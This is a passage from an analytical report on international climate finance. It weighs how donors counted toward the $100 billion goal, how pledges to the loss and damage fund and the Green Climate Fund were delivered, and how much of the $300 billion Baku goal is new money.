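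Nobody outside the donor government has to approve the score, and donors have counted some strange projects. A 2023 Reuters investigation, recounted in the American environmental magazine Grist, found that money tagged towards the $100 billion had helped open a coal plant in Bangladesh and paid for the expansion of an Italian gelato chain. Pieter Pauw, a climate finance specialist at the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, told Grist he had heard of a basketball field in the Philippines that counted as climate finance.

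Few people in Copenhagen in 2009 can have thought they were being promised coal plants, though a donor might argue that this one burns less coal per unit of electricity than an older plant. The gelato is hard to defend on any grounds. These examples prove that the checks were poor, but they can't be used to estimate how much of the total is mislabelled, because reporters who look for absurd projects will find those rather than typical ones.

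A systematic review of project records shows the scale of the problem better than anecdotes do. Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli conducted one in a 2022 paper in *Nature Climate Change* and proposed a consistent way to estimate bilateral climate finance. Kowalzig and colleagues cite the paper, along with studies by CARE and others, as evidence that donors have been too generous both in tagging projects as climate-related and in the percentage of each project's funding they count.

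Oxfam's recount gives a rough idea of how much the totals depend on judgements about climate relevance. Its low estimate applies the strictest percentages that any donor uses, 30 percent for projects with a score of 1 and 85 percent for those with a score of 2. Its high estimate mostly accepts the donors' own percentages but counts no more than half the cost of a project that scores 1 on a single aim. For bilateral grants in 2024, the estimates are $14.8 billion and $22.1 billion. Grants need no adjustment for repayment, so the whole $7.3 billion difference comes from those judgements.

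Including grants that came through banks and funds, Oxfam's range is about $22 billion to $30 billion. The top is close to the OECD's $29.7 billion, and the bottom is about a quarter below the OECD figure. The comparison is rough because the two counts use somewhat different data, but it suggests that tagging matters much less than how loans and private money are treated. Oxfam draws the same conclusion from its overall results.

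Oxfam's figures could be too low or too high. Oxfam admits that a wide spread of percentages could mean that the strict donors are too cautious, but thinks this is unlikely because donors face political pressure to report high totals. That seems right, but Oxfam also accepts the development banks' estimates of their own climate spending without any reduction, and the banks provide more climate finance than bilateral donors do. If the banks overstate their spending, Oxfam's figures are too high as well.

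### Money that was already aid

Skounti and Erzini Vernoit write that Britain cut its overall aid while seeking credit for a larger climate pledge. The government later said it now routinely counts 30 percent of its humanitarian work in the countries most vulnerable to climate change as climate finance. Oxfam and CARE say Britain reclassified £1.7 billion of humanitarian and development spending in ways that helped it towards its climate target.

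How much of a donor's climate finance counts as additional depends on the baseline. Imagine a donor with a national income of $1 trillion. In 2009 it gave $4 billion in aid, of which $0.2 billion was for climate projects. In 2022 it gives $5 billion, of which $1.5 billion is for climate projects. Three reasonable baselines give three answers:

| Baseline | Climate finance that counts as new ($ billion) |
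|---|---|
| Climate spending in 2009 | 1.3 |
| Total aid in 2009 | 1.0 |
| The UN aid target of 0.7 percent of national income | 0 |

The first test shows a large increase. Under the second, at most $1 billion is new, because total aid rose by only that much and other aid fell by $0.3 billion. Under the third, none of the money is new, because the donor should already have been giving $7 billion in aid under a target set in 1970.

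Estimates of how much of the money was new vary just as widely. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found in 2021 that $43.6 billion of the $78.9 billion the OECD originally reported for 2018, or about 55 percent, was new since 2009, according to Skounti and Erzini Vernoit. For 2022, the think tank estimated that over a third of the money developed countries provided came from existing aid, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

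CARE measured how much public climate finance from 2011 to 2020 was additional to development aid, using two baselines. It found that 48 percent was additional to the aid donors gave in 2009. Campaigners tend to quote the lower figure of 7 percent, which uses the target of giving 0.7 percent of national income as aid.

The 0.7 percent baseline is too strict to be much use in judging the $100 billion goal. Only four countries reached that aid target in 2024. A donor that doubled its aid from 0.2 to 0.4 percent of national income, and put the whole increase into climate projects, would have provided nothing new by this test. The test measures how far most donors have fallen short of the older promise. The 2009 baseline is more suitable, and using it, both the think tank and the charity find that roughly half of the money was new, which is a large sum as well as a large shortfall. Critics cite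 the Center for Global Development's work against donors, but it also implies that rich countries provided over $40 billion a year more than they had before Copenhagen.

Critics have a stronger case that donors broke a promise on the much smaller sum of $30 billion pledged for 2010 to 2012. Some donors argue that the requirement for new money never covered the whole $100 billion, but that defence does not work for the $30 billion. Oxfam found at the time that donors had pledged two-thirds of this money before the Copenhagen conference and that over three-quarters was not additional to existing aid commitments. The World Resources Institute concluded that only Norway had provided money beyond the 0.7 percent aid target.

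In the UN talks, developing countries have pressed for a common definition of climate finance that covers additionality, and developed countries have tended not to support one. The OECD does not separate new money from old, which would require choosing a baseline that its members had refused to choose.

How much recipients lose depends on what the money would otherwise have bought. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, warns that funding climate projects at the expense of other development aid makes people more vulnerable to climate shocks. Oxfam and CARE estimate that climate projects now account for about a quarter of aid budgets. Some of these projects, such as irrigation or storm-proof clinics, would be good development projects anyway. Others, such as a large solar farm in a middle-income country, are a poor substitute for vaccines in a low-income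 one.

### Who decides what counts

Among governments, India has been especially critical of the OECD's count. In a 2018 paper summarised by Skounti and Erzini Vernoit, a unit of the Indian finance ministry argued that the true figures were much smaller. Under the ministry's definition of climate finance, which combines the objections above, money has to be new and additional, loans count only for the part that is a gift, and a development bank's own statement that part of a project serves the climate is not sufficient proof.

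Applying all of India's tests would probably give a lower figure than Oxfam's, because Oxfam deducts nothing for additionality and accepts the banks' statements.

Critics also object to the OECD counting the money, because it does so at the donors' request. The Climate Action Network, the largest alliance of environmental groups at the UN talks, has never accepted the OECD's figures and often uses Oxfam's instead. This is a fair complaint about how governments set up the process, but there is little evidence that OECD staff have distorted the results. They reported that donors missed the goal in 2020 and 2021, although their members would have preferred success. Oxfam and CARE call the OECD's progress reports "of high technical quality". The OECD also credits donors with considerably less mobilised private finance than they claim in their own reports to the UN.

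The UN climate secretariat publishes a narrower count than the OECD. Climate Funds Update, a research project that tracks climate funds, reports that the UN's latest assessment put public finance from developed countries at an average of $58 billion a year for 2021 and 2022. The OECD's average for those years was about $103 billion in total and $82 billion for public finance alone. The two public finance figures probably differ because the OECD's includes a share of development banks' lending, while the UN's covers what governments themselves provide, including their general contributions to international institutions.

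Both approaches are defensible. If a donor pays $1 into a bank and the bank can then lend $4, the recipient country receives $4 at a cost of $1 to the donor's taxpayers. The Accord's word "mobilizing" favours the OECD's approach, but if the $100 billion is taken to mean money from donors' budgets, little more than half of it arrived.

### Inflation

When donors reached the $100 billion goal, the money bought much less than it would have in 2009. US consumer prices rose by about 21 percent between 2009 and 2020, 36 percent by 2022 and 46 percent by 2024. The original sum is equivalent to about $139 billion to $150 billion today, depending on the price index and the end date.

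If governments had tied the goal to that index, they would have had to mobilise $121 billion in 2020, when they reached $83.3 billion, and $136 billion in 2022, when they reached $115.9 billion. They would also have missed it in 2023 and 2024, when the official totals were each worth about $93 billion in 2009 money. The small increase between those two years was entirely due to inflation.

Governments did not tie the goal to inflation, however, and most public pledges are not adjusted for it either. Developing countries' negotiators could have asked for an inflation clause in 2009 or 2010, but inflation in rich countries was very low then, which may be why it mattered less to them than the size of the sum. The inflation objection is therefore weak as an accusation of bad faith, but critics are right that inflation reduces what the money can buy, and this applies in full to every dollar, including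 the grants.

Inflation also reduced the value of the pledge during the delay, so $100 billion provided in 2022 was worth about 12 percent less than the same sum in 2020.

### One year under different rules

The best test is 2022, because it was the first year donors met the goal by the official count. The table shows the effect of each rule separately.

| Rule | 2022 total ($ billion) |
|---|---|
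| Official OECD count | 115.9 |
| Public finance only, with loans at face value | 91.6 |
| Official count in 2009 prices | about 85 |
| Official count without money from existing aid | below about 85 |
| Oxfam's recount with OECD-style discount rates | 35–43.5 |
| Oxfam's own recount | 28–35 |
| Grants only | 25.6 |
| Public finance above the 0.7 percent aid target | about 6 |

Two rows rest on assumptions. The fourth subtracts a third of public finance, assuming that the Center for Global Development's estimate refers to public money. If the estimate refers to the total, the result is below $77 billion. The last row applies CARE's 7 percent to public finance in 2022, although that figure is an average for 2011 to 2020.

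The deductions cannot simply be added together, because they can overlap. If a donor relabels an old loan as climate finance, Oxfam's method already removes most of it, and deducting it again for additionality would count the same fault twice.

Only the official count exceeds $100 billion, and the lowest estimate is about a twentieth of it. Almost all of the difference comes from disagreement about what donors had promised. Even if the OECD and Oxfam agreed on every loan and grant made in 2022, their totals could still be $80 billion apart, because the OECD counts the finance donors helped to arrange, while Oxfam counts only what they gave away. More data would not settle that disagreement, or the ones over whether to adjust for inflation and whether to include private investment.

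The dispute about project tags is mainly factual. An independent reviewer could read the project files and decide whether a road or a coal plant served a climate purpose, although how much of a mixed project to count would remain a matter of judgement. To reverse the official result for 2022 on these grounds alone, critics would have to show that at least $15.9 billion, or about 14 percent of the total, had no real climate purpose, which is conceivable. For 2024 they would have to show this for $36.7 billion, far more than a few mislabelled projects could account for.

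The dispute over additionality is partly about facts, such as how much aid a government gave in 2009, and partly about whether the government owed new money at all, which depends on how one reads the promise.

The claim that donors never met the goal is hard to sustain, because the 2009 terms did not rule out loans or private investment. But a government that expected the full $100 billion a year to come as grants would have seen about a quarter of that in 2022, or less than a fifth in 2009 prices.

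## From pledge to payment: the loss and damage fund and the Green Climate Fund

Disputes over what to count mostly disappear when governments pledge money to a fund with its own bank account. The loss and damage fund is small and new, and by early December 2026 it had not paid any country. The Green Climate Fund, which governments set up in 2010 to pay for emission cuts and adaptation, is far larger. It has been through three rounds of pledging, so it offers better evidence of how pledges turn out.

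### Pledges to the loss and damage fund

Governments pledged about $661 million to the loss and damage fund at the Dubai conference in late 2023. Germany, France, Italy and the United Arab Emirates each offered roughly $100 million, together more than 60 percent of the total. The Emirates had no obligation under the climate treaties to contribute. The United States pledged $17.5 million.

Governments have added little since. The only sums Climate Funds Update (2026) lists for 2025 are $16 million from Iceland, Japan, Latvia and Luxembourg together and $23 million from Spain. According to Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027*, pledges had reached $822 million by April 2026, and governments had paid in $448 million of that.

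| Date | Pledged ($ million) | Paid in ($ million) | Delivery ratio (paid in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 789 | 348 | 0.44 |
| February 2026 | 817 | 446 | 0.55 |
| April 2026 | 822 | 448 | 0.55 |
| 7 July 2026 | 799 | 474 | 0.59 |

The November figures come from CVF-V20 (2025), a group of climate-vulnerable countries, and the February figures from Climate Funds Update. The July figures come from the World Bank, the fund's interim trustee, and are reported in *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network. The July total is the sum of $474 million available to the fund, $128 million that governments had signed but not paid, and $197 million pledged but not signed. It is slightly below April's total, probably because exchange rates moved and the fund had spent some money on running costs.

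Two years after Dubai, governments had paid in 44 percent of their pledges, and seven or eight months later they had paid in 59 percent. Most of the increase came between November and February, when the fund received almost $100 million. In July the signed ratio was 0.75 and the disbursed ratio was zero.

Italy accounted for the largest part of the gap in October 2025. Climate Home News (2025) reported that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had promised €100 million in Dubai, but that her government had not signed a formal agreement. An adviser at the Italian think tank Ecco could find no mention of the fund in official documents. If Italy had still not signed by July 2026, its pledge made up more than half of the unsigned money.

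The money committed in signed agreements is also slow to arrive. The fund expects about $48 million of it in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028. If governments pay on that schedule but sign no further agreements, the paid-in ratio will level off at about 0.75 in 2028, five years after the Dubai summit.

### Requests, the first award and COP31

In April 2025 the fund's board approved a start-up programme of $250 million, known as the Barbados Implementation Modalities, with grants of $5 million to $20 million. Half of the money is for small island states and the least developed countries. The fund opened its first call for proposals that November.

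Countries requested far more than the programme could fund. The board received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, according to Hong (2026), in *Loss and Damage Fund board meeting reveals friction over World Bank role*. The requests came from 119 countries and averaged about $16 million, not far below the maximum. In July 2026 the board added $92 million to the programme, bringing the total to $342 million. This covers 12 percent of the amount requested, or about 21 grants of average size.

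That decision used up much of what the fund had left. Before the July meeting it had $196.5 million that it had not yet allocated. The board then committed $100 million, including an $8 million oversight fee, which by subtraction leaves about $96.5 million. (Palmuu's article puts the remainder at less than a million dollars, which does not fit its own figures.)

The fund had warned in April that it might exhaust its capital by the end of 2027, as Climate Home News' *New loss and damage fund could run out of money next year* (2026) reported. The figures support this warning, since all the unpaid pledges and unallocated money add up to a little over $420 million, enough for one more programme of about the same size. Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, a Heinrich Böll Foundation briefing, feared that the fund could remain "a largely empty shell" even if it wrote good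 rules.

A formal round of new pledges will start in 2027 at the earliest. The board had meant to finish a fundraising strategy in late 2025 but adopted only the first stage of one in July 2026. At that meeting, developed countries successfully opposed a high-level pledging event for 2026. They also wanted a line about new contributions to say "encouraging" instead of "urging". The board kept "urging", which did not oblige them to pay anything.

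The board had also planned to approve its first grants in July. Staff had processed four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, worth $77.4 million, but the board did not consider them and put off its first funding decisions until December. In September, the Lowy Institute's *Nepal's floods will test whether loss and damage funds can actually work* noted that no country had received any money.

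By then the fund faced an emergency it had no procedure for. On 26 August 2026 a flood on the Bhote Koshi river killed thousands of people in Nepal. Two ministers wrote to the fund five days later, and on 2 September fourteen board members asked for an extraordinary meeting. The board met on 22 October, 57 days after the flood, and provisionally set aside $21.6 million. Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* (2026) calls this the first money allocated to any country since the fund's creation.

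News reports also gave the sum as $20 million. Both figures are probably right, since Nepal had asked for $20 million and the extra $1.6 million matches the 8 percent oversight fee on the original start-up programme. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) puts the country's recovery needs at about $4.7 billion, of which $20 million is 0.4 percent. The sum is small because of the maximum grant size, not because any donor failed to pay. But a $20 million maximum makes sense only for a fund with very little money.

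Nepal does not have the money yet. According to CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026), the award still needs final approval. Awale, in *Not the best climate for climate finance*, writes that the board agreed reluctantly and attached conditions. Giri (2026), in *Nepal seeks urgent climate finance after Bhotekoshi flood*, gives 10 December as the expected date of the next regular board meeting, so that is the first chance for any country to get a final decision.

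The UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, COP31, did little to speed this up. Its main political text collapsed, but governments adopted a separate decision on the fund. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that an early draft called on developed countries to provide "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". A later draft only recognised the importance of adequate and predictable resources, and the final text left out even that. Developing countries also wanted instructions to create a rapid payment procedure, so that the next disaster would not need an extraordinary meeting. The EU called this micromanaging, and the final text only encourages the board to learn from its response to Nepal. The fund had not yet approved its first requests, and New Zealand argued that guidance before then was premature.

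### How the pledges compare with the damage

Campaigners usually compare the fund with the cost of climate damage, most often put at $395 billion in 2025. The economist Massimo Tavoni and colleagues published that estimate in 2024 in *Nature Reviews Earth & Environment*, with a range of $128 billion to $937 billion. News stories such as e-mc2.gr's *Wealthy nations accused of delaying loss and damage fund with slow payments* tend to leave out the range.

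The range is wide because the estimate depends on choices that nobody can settle with data alone. Modellers must decide how much of a flood's cost to attribute to climate change, whether to put a price on lost lives or abandoned land, and how much of the loss a country should bear itself. Climate change's share is hard to determine even for a single disaster. Arabinda Misra of the TERI University in India told ThePrint that the Nepal flood fits a pattern of damage from warming, but that it was too early to say scientists had confirmed the cause.

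Other estimates differ in date and purpose. *Climate loss and damage fund*, by Pill and Hammersley, cites a group of climate finance experts who put the need at $200 billion to $400 billion a year by 2030. Developing countries have asked for $100 billion a year by 2030. In April 2026, more than 200 organisations asked for at least $50 billion a year from 2027, rising to $400 billion by 2035.

The choice among these figures hardly matters for judging the fund. Its total pledges by April 2026 equal 0.2 percent of $395 billion, 0.6 percent of the bottom of Tavoni's range and 0.8 percent of what developing countries asked for. Even these percentages overstate how much of the need the pledges cover, because they compare pledges collected over more than two years with the need in one year.

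Donors never promised to cover the damage, though, so they did not break a promise by giving so little. Misra describes the fund as deliberately not a compensation mechanism, with no admission of fault, no formula linking a country's payment to its emissions, and no claim that a victim could enforce. Even if donors promptly paid every pledge, almost all of the damage would remain uncovered.

### Three rounds at the Green Climate Fund

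The Green Climate Fund asks governments for money every four or five years. The first three columns of amounts in the table come from its *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026), a tracker dated 31 July that covers the rounds of 2014, 2019 and 2023. These amounts are in millions of dollars, at the exchange rates the fund fixed for each round. The last column adds the American pledges that the tracker leaves out.

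| Round | Pledged | Signed | Paid in | Paid in ÷ pledged | With the missing US pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9,322 | 9,311 | 9,311 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2019 | 9,868 | 9,868 | 9,845 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2023 | 10,498 | 10,009 | 5,521 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The tracker overstates how much of the 2014 round was delivered because it shows only pledges that still stand. The United States pledged $3 billion in 2014 but is listed at $2 billion, so the $1 billion it never paid is missing from the pledged total as well as the paid total. The only unpaid amounts shown are $6 million from Peru and $5.2 million from Colombia, neither of them a rich country. The delivery ratio calculated from the tracker is therefore 1.00, although about a tenth of the money originally pledged never came.

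The United States was also slow to deliver the money it did pay. The Obama administration paid $1 billion before leaving office in January 2017, and the second billion arrived in 2023, nine years after the pledge. That December the Biden administration pledged another $3 billion for the new round. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the outstanding $4 billion, so the United States has delivered a third of the $6 billion it promised in the two rounds.

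Governments other than the United States paid 99.8 percent of their 2014 pledges. In the 2019 round, to which the United States pledged nothing, the only shortfall was €20 million from Italy. Across both rounds, governments eventually paid about 95 percent of what they pledged, if the missing American billion counts as a broken promise. The signed 2014 pledges were also mostly gifts. The fund calculates their grant equivalent at 95 percent of face value, because only France and Canada included loans.

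The 2023 round is harder to judge because it runs until the end of 2027. By July 2026 Sweden had paid its whole pledge, Germany and Japan half of theirs, and South Korea less than a quarter. Italy had paid none of its €300 million. Since Italy paid its 2014 pledge in full and almost all of its 2019 one, it seems to be paying late rather than defaulting, which is mildly encouraging for the loss and damage fund.

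A government can also pay its pledge in full and still deliver fewer dollars than expected if its currency falls. Japan pledged ¥165 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2023, worth $1.22 billion at the fund's reference rate. The unpaid half was worth $612 million at that rate but only $524 million at the July 2026 rate. The loss and damage fund has also lost about $6 million to exchange rates.

### What a signature secured

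A government's contract with either fund is called a contribution agreement. The Green Climate Fund aims to have every pledge signed within a year. It has nearly managed this for the 2023 round if the cancelled American pledge is excluded. The only other unsigned amounts are a French loan of €415 million and a Canadian grant of C$54 million, together 5 percent of the total. With the American $3 billion included, 26 percent of the money pledged in 2023 was unsigned in July 2026. At about the same date, 25 percent of the money pledged to the loss and damage fund was unsigned, spread over more donors.

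Pledges that were never signed into contribution agreements have a poor payment record. The Biden administration never signed an agreement for its $3 billion pledge, so the next administration could drop it without breaking a contract. Congress must also approve the money, so whether a president's pledge is paid depends partly on the next Congress.

Until 2026, it was reasonable to treat a signed pledge as nearly equivalent to cash. According to the tracker, governments had paid $19.16 billion of the $19.18 billion they signed for in the 2014 and 2019 rounds, or 99.9 percent. The true share may be a little lower if the fund has removed from the total any signed amounts that governments later withdrew.

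Britain weakened that case in May 2026, when it halved its 2023 pledge while cutting its aid budget. The original pledge was £1.62 billion ($2 billion), second only to Germany's among those still on the tracker, and Britain had signed for all of it. At the end of July, the tracker still listed the full amount, with £655 million paid.

Halving Britain's pledge removes about £811 million, or $1 billion at the Green Climate Fund's exchange rate. The cut equals 84 percent of what Britain still owed and a tenth of the total that governments had signed agreements to give in the round. At the loss and damage fund's July meeting, a representative of women's groups called the cut a breach of a signed agreement. The Green Climate Fund can protest, but it has no practical way to make a government pay.

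| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges affected | $3 billion (2014) and $3 billion (2023) | $2 billion (2023) |
| Signed | Not in full | In full |
| Paid | $2 billion | about $0.8 billion |
| Cancelled | $4 billion | about $1 billion |
| Share of pledge lost | 67 percent | 50 percent |

Britain signed its pledge and still cut it by half, whereas the United States cancelled all of its unsigned 2023 pledge. The signature may have limited the British cut, but two cases can't establish this, because the two governments also differ greatly in their attitude to climate policy. Some signed pledges are also conditional, and the tracker marks those of Canada, Denmark, Finland and Norway as subject to parliamentary approval.

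The British case has made members of the loss and damage fund's board nervous about promissory notes. A promissory note is a written, unconditional promise to pay when the fund asks, so the donor keeps the cash until then. Both funds count notes as money received. In July 2026 the loss and damage fund held $26.7 million in notes, and Richard Sherman of South Africa warned the board against "spending what we actually don't have". The French member and the World Bank replied that notes are legally binding and as good as cash. Without the notes, the July paid-in ratio would be 0.56 instead of 0.59.

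The British cut does not support the worry, though Sherman was right to ask. Britain had already handed over £655 million in cash and notes, less than the £811 million that remains of its pledge, so it could make the whole cut from money it had signed for but not yet deposited. So far, a deposited note has been safer than a signed agreement alone. The loss and damage fund already counts cash and notes, but not signed agreements that donors have yet to pay, when it works out how much it can award.

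The cancellations also limit the 2023 round to at most $9.5 billion of the $13.5 billion that governments originally promised, a ratio of 0.70. They removed the American pledge of $3 billion and half of the British pledge. Reaching $9.5 billion would still require France and Canada to sign their remaining amounts and everyone else to pay in full.

### Whether new funds simply start slowly

Donors can reasonably defend the loss and damage fund's record. A new fund needs a board, staff, a host and rules before it can spend anything, and a treasury has little reason to send cash that will sit in an account. In July 2026 the fund had $474 million and had paid nothing to countries, so no approved project was waiting for a late donor to pay.

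The Green Climate Fund's history partly supports the first half of this defence. It approved its first projects in 2015, about five years after governments agreed to create it. Governments agreed to create the loss and damage fund in November 2022, so it will have taken four years if its board approves grants in December 2026. Measuring from the pledges would unfairly make the loss and damage fund look much slower, because the Green Climate Fund spent years on its rules before asking for money, while the loss and damage fund received its first pledges as soon as governments put it into operation. By that measure, the Green Climate Fund took one year from its 2014 pledging conference, and the loss and damage fund would take three.

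The fund has nevertheless missed its own dates. It planned the start-up programme for 2025 and 2026, and in April 2025 e-mc2.gr's *Loss and damage fund to hand out $250 million in initial phase* reported that the fund would spend the money by the end of 2026. In October 2025, GMA News Online's *Ahead of COP30* cited an observer of the board who said countries might get access by the middle of 2026. Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next* reported that the fund's director expected money to flow before the end of that year. If the board approves grants on 10 December, the fund will have three weeks to pay them on that schedule. Late donors did not cause this delay, since the fund had more than enough cash for the four requests ready in July. It was still settling basic procedures, such as how to pay governments directly, which Loss and Damage Collaboration's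 *From plans to action* lists among the decisions of April 2026.

The argument about unspent money was sound until about the start of 2026 but has weakened since. When the fund had no requests, late payments harmed nobody. Once it had $2.8 billion in requests, its cash and notes limited what the board could promise. If donors had already paid their pledges in full, the board could have promised about 20 more average-sized grants.

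Unspent money does not excuse a failure to sign either, because signing an agreement takes no cash out of a treasury. A donor that does not want its money to sit idle can deposit a promissory note, and France and the World Bank defended notes to the board on this basis. Two and a half years after Dubai, governments still had not signed agreements for $197 million of their pledges. That delay therefore needs another explanation, such as a finance ministry that never budgeted for the pledge.

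The speed of payment counts somewhat in donors' favour. By July 2026 governments had paid 59 percent of the money pledged to the loss and damage fund and 53 percent of what the tracker lists for the Green Climate Fund's 2023 round, which began about two months earlier. The Green Climate Fund is experienced and has plenty of projects, yet it was collecting no faster, so paying in instalments seems to be normal. Donors had paid 79 percent of the money covered by signed agreements with the loss and damage fund, compared with 55 percent at the Green Climate Fund. The loss and damage fund's difficulty is in getting large pledges and signed agreements.

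Even when donors pay their pledges in full, the money can also stall before it helps the people it is meant for. Down To Earth's *Green Climate Fund responds to query on seven-year delay* covers a project in Nepal to reduce the danger from glaciers. When the magazine asked about the delay, the fund gave little more than the dates of approval and implementation.

The Green Climate Fund can no longer argue that it lacks projects to finance. It approved more than $3 billion in 2026, its second record year in a row (Green Climate Fund, *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year*, 2026). At that rate, the roughly $9 billion of signed pledges left after Britain's cut would run out in less than three years of a four-year round, not counting repayments and money carried over from earlier rounds. The fund is already collecting pledges for the next round. The first came from Solomon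 Islands, one of the countries the fund is meant to help, as Green Climate Fund (2026) announced in Antalya in November.

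## The $300 billion goal: how much of it is new money

Governments adopted the $300 billion goal in Baku on 24 November 2024 to succeed the $100 billion goal. Its deadline is 2035, so nobody can measure its delivery ratio yet. But analysts can estimate how much climate finance would have grown without the new goal, and most of their estimates imply that only a small part of the $300 billion is new money.

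### What governments agreed

The UNFCCC decision *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024) calls on "all actors" to raise climate finance from all public and private sources to at least $1.3 trillion a year by 2035. Within that, it sets a goal of at least $300 billion a year by then, "with developed country Parties taking the lead".

The $1.3 trillion is closer to an estimate of need than to a pledge, because nobody in particular has to provide it. The World Resources Institute cites expert advice that about $650 billion of it would have to be cross-border private money. One estimate put private climate finance for developing countries other than China at around $15 billion in 2022. The call for $1.3 trillion was followed by a roadmap of suggested actions. Carbon Brief's *COP30* quotes the roadmap's drafters describing it as a "coherent reference framework".

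The $300 billion goal covers the same broad mix of public and private sources as the $100 billion goal, with two additions. All climate finance from development banks can count, whereas the OECD credited only the developed countries' share toward the $100 billion goal. Developing countries can also choose to count the climate finance they give each other.

The obligation on developed countries is looser than before. In Copenhagen they committed to mobilise the whole $100 billion, but in Baku they agreed only to take the lead on the $300 billion, without defining what share that requires. As in 2009, the goal sets no national shares and is not adjusted for inflation. It also drops the words "new and additional", an omission that *The $300 Billion COP-Out*, a Center for Global Development commentary, calls a red flag.

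The only interim target is for the UN climate funds to at least triple their yearly outflows from their 2022 level by 2030. A UN committee will report on progress every two years from 2028, and governments will review the decision in 2030. Governments have until June 2028 to submit figures for 2025 and 2026. If that cycle continues, the figures for 2035 will be due in June 2038.

### What each side wanted and how each reads the deal

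Developing countries had asked for far more than $300 billion. According to NRDC's *Getting from Here to There*, the African Group wanted $1.3 trillion a year by 2030 and the Arab Group $1.1 trillion a year from 2025, including $441 billion of public money. Many developing countries said that around $600 billion a year should come from rich countries' public budgets. Fortune (2024) reported that the least developed countries wanted $220 billion a year for themselves, almost three-quarters of the final sum.

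Developed countries proposed no official figure until the last two days of a year-long process. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Climate Change, they first offered $200 billion, then $250 billion, and then $300 billion after the conference had overrun. The COP29 Presidency said the draft containing the $250 billion figure reflected the developed countries' submission. India's negotiator, Chandni Raina, asked to speak before the decision but did not get the chance. Eco-Business' *Climate talks avoid collapse with last-hour US$300 billion deal* reported that she told the hall the adoption had been "stage-managed".

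Leaders of rich countries presented the result as a tripling. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, welcomed the wider group of contributors as a matter of fairness. Michai Robertson, who negotiated for the small island states, called the same provision an "accounting trick" because the added contributors were already providing the money. Britain and Germany later wrote, in White and Flasbarth's *Open letter on climate finance* (2025), that they were committed to being "amongst the countries taking the lead", a phrase that does not commit them to any particular share.

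Developed and developing countries still disagree about who owes the money. Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide finance, while other parts of Article 9 cover voluntary support from other countries and the mobilising of money from all sources. Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, reports that at the Antalya talks developing countries wanted to discuss Article 9.1 and developed countries kept returning to the other parts. The Baku decision supports the developed countries' reading slightly better, because it covers money "from a wide variety of sources" and invites others to contribute. But it also reaffirms Article 9, so developed countries' obligation under Article 9.1 still stands.

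### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

To estimate the new money, an analyst subtracts a baseline, the climate finance that would have flowed in 2035 without the goal, from $300 billion. Prices will rise in the meantime, so the difference then has to be converted into today's money:

$$N = \frac{300 - B}{(1+\pi)^{11}}$$

Here *N* is the new money in billions of 2024 dollars, *B* is the baseline in 2035 dollars, π is the yearly inflation rate, and 11 is the number of years from 2024 to 2035.

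One way to set the baseline is to add up the plans that existed before Baku, as four research and campaign groups did. *Why the $300bn climate-finance goal is even less ambitious than it seems* (Gabbatiss, 2024) sets out their results. The table compares them with the OECD's figures for 2022, in billions of dollars. It combines export credits with bilateral finance, which is apparently how the groups arrived at $50 billion.

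| Source | 2022 | 2030, on existing plans | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral finance and export credits | 43.4 | 50 | 6.6 |
| Development banks and climate funds | 50.6 | 89 | 38.4 |
| Private finance mobilised | 21.9 | 58 | 36.1 |
| Total | 115.9 | 197 | 81.1 |

The development banks had promised $120 billion a year by 2030, of which $84 billion would be credited to developed countries under the old rules. Banks, funds and private investors account for more than 90 percent of the expected increase.

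On the same path, finance would reach about $250 billion in 2035, so the goal would add about $50 billion. Joe Thwaites of the American environmental group NRDC, who worked on the analysis, concluded that $300 billion was "eminently achievable" with little or no extra effort from national budgets. The 2035 estimate is less reliable than the 2030 one because it extends a trend beyond the date of any actual plan.

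*Baselines for the New Climate Goal* (Mitchell and Wickstead 2024), published by the Center for Global Development, ignored the plans and assumed that donors would make the same effort as before. It started from the OECD total for 2022 and increased it in line with donors' national incomes (just under 2 percent a year) and inflation (3 percent), reaching $222 billion in 2035. According to a closing note, an error made this about 2.5 percent too high, so the corrected figure is about $217 billion. After Baku, the think tank used a rounded $220 billion, which leaves $80 billion of the $300 billion goal to be found.

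This baseline depends on the starting year. Climate finance grew faster than incomes and prices after 2022, reaching $136.7 billion in 2024. If it grew from there at the rate used in the baseline, it would reach $233 billion in 2035.

The new rule on development banks matters more. The OECD's total for 2024 left out $20.8 billion attributed to developing countries' shares in the banks, which the new goal counts. If those shares also mobilised private money in proportion, that would add about $7 billion. Under the new rules, the climate finance provided and mobilised was therefore already about $165 billion when governments adopted the goal, or 55 percent of the target. If it grew in line with incomes and prices, it would reach $280 billion by 2035.

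| Baseline | Level in 2035 ($ billion) | Left for the goal to add ($ billion) | The same in 2024 money ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plans, extended to 2035 | 250 | 50 | 36 |
| 2022 total, growing with income and prices | 220 | 80 | 58 |
| 2024 total, growing with income and prices | 233 | 67 | 49 |
| 2024 total with all development bank money | 280 | 20 | 14 |

The new money is therefore between 7 and 27 percent of the $300 billion. The last row is the fairest comparison because its goal and baseline follow the same counting rules. CGD similarly wrote that planned bank reforms and the accounting change could bring finance close to $300 billion without further effort.

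All four baselines assume that donors would at least have maintained their effort without the goal. If they would have cut their spending instead, more of the $300 billion is new in the sense that the goal prevented a loss. The aid cuts of 2025 make this a real possibility, but it is hard to test because those cuts happened with the goal in place.

### Contributions from developing countries

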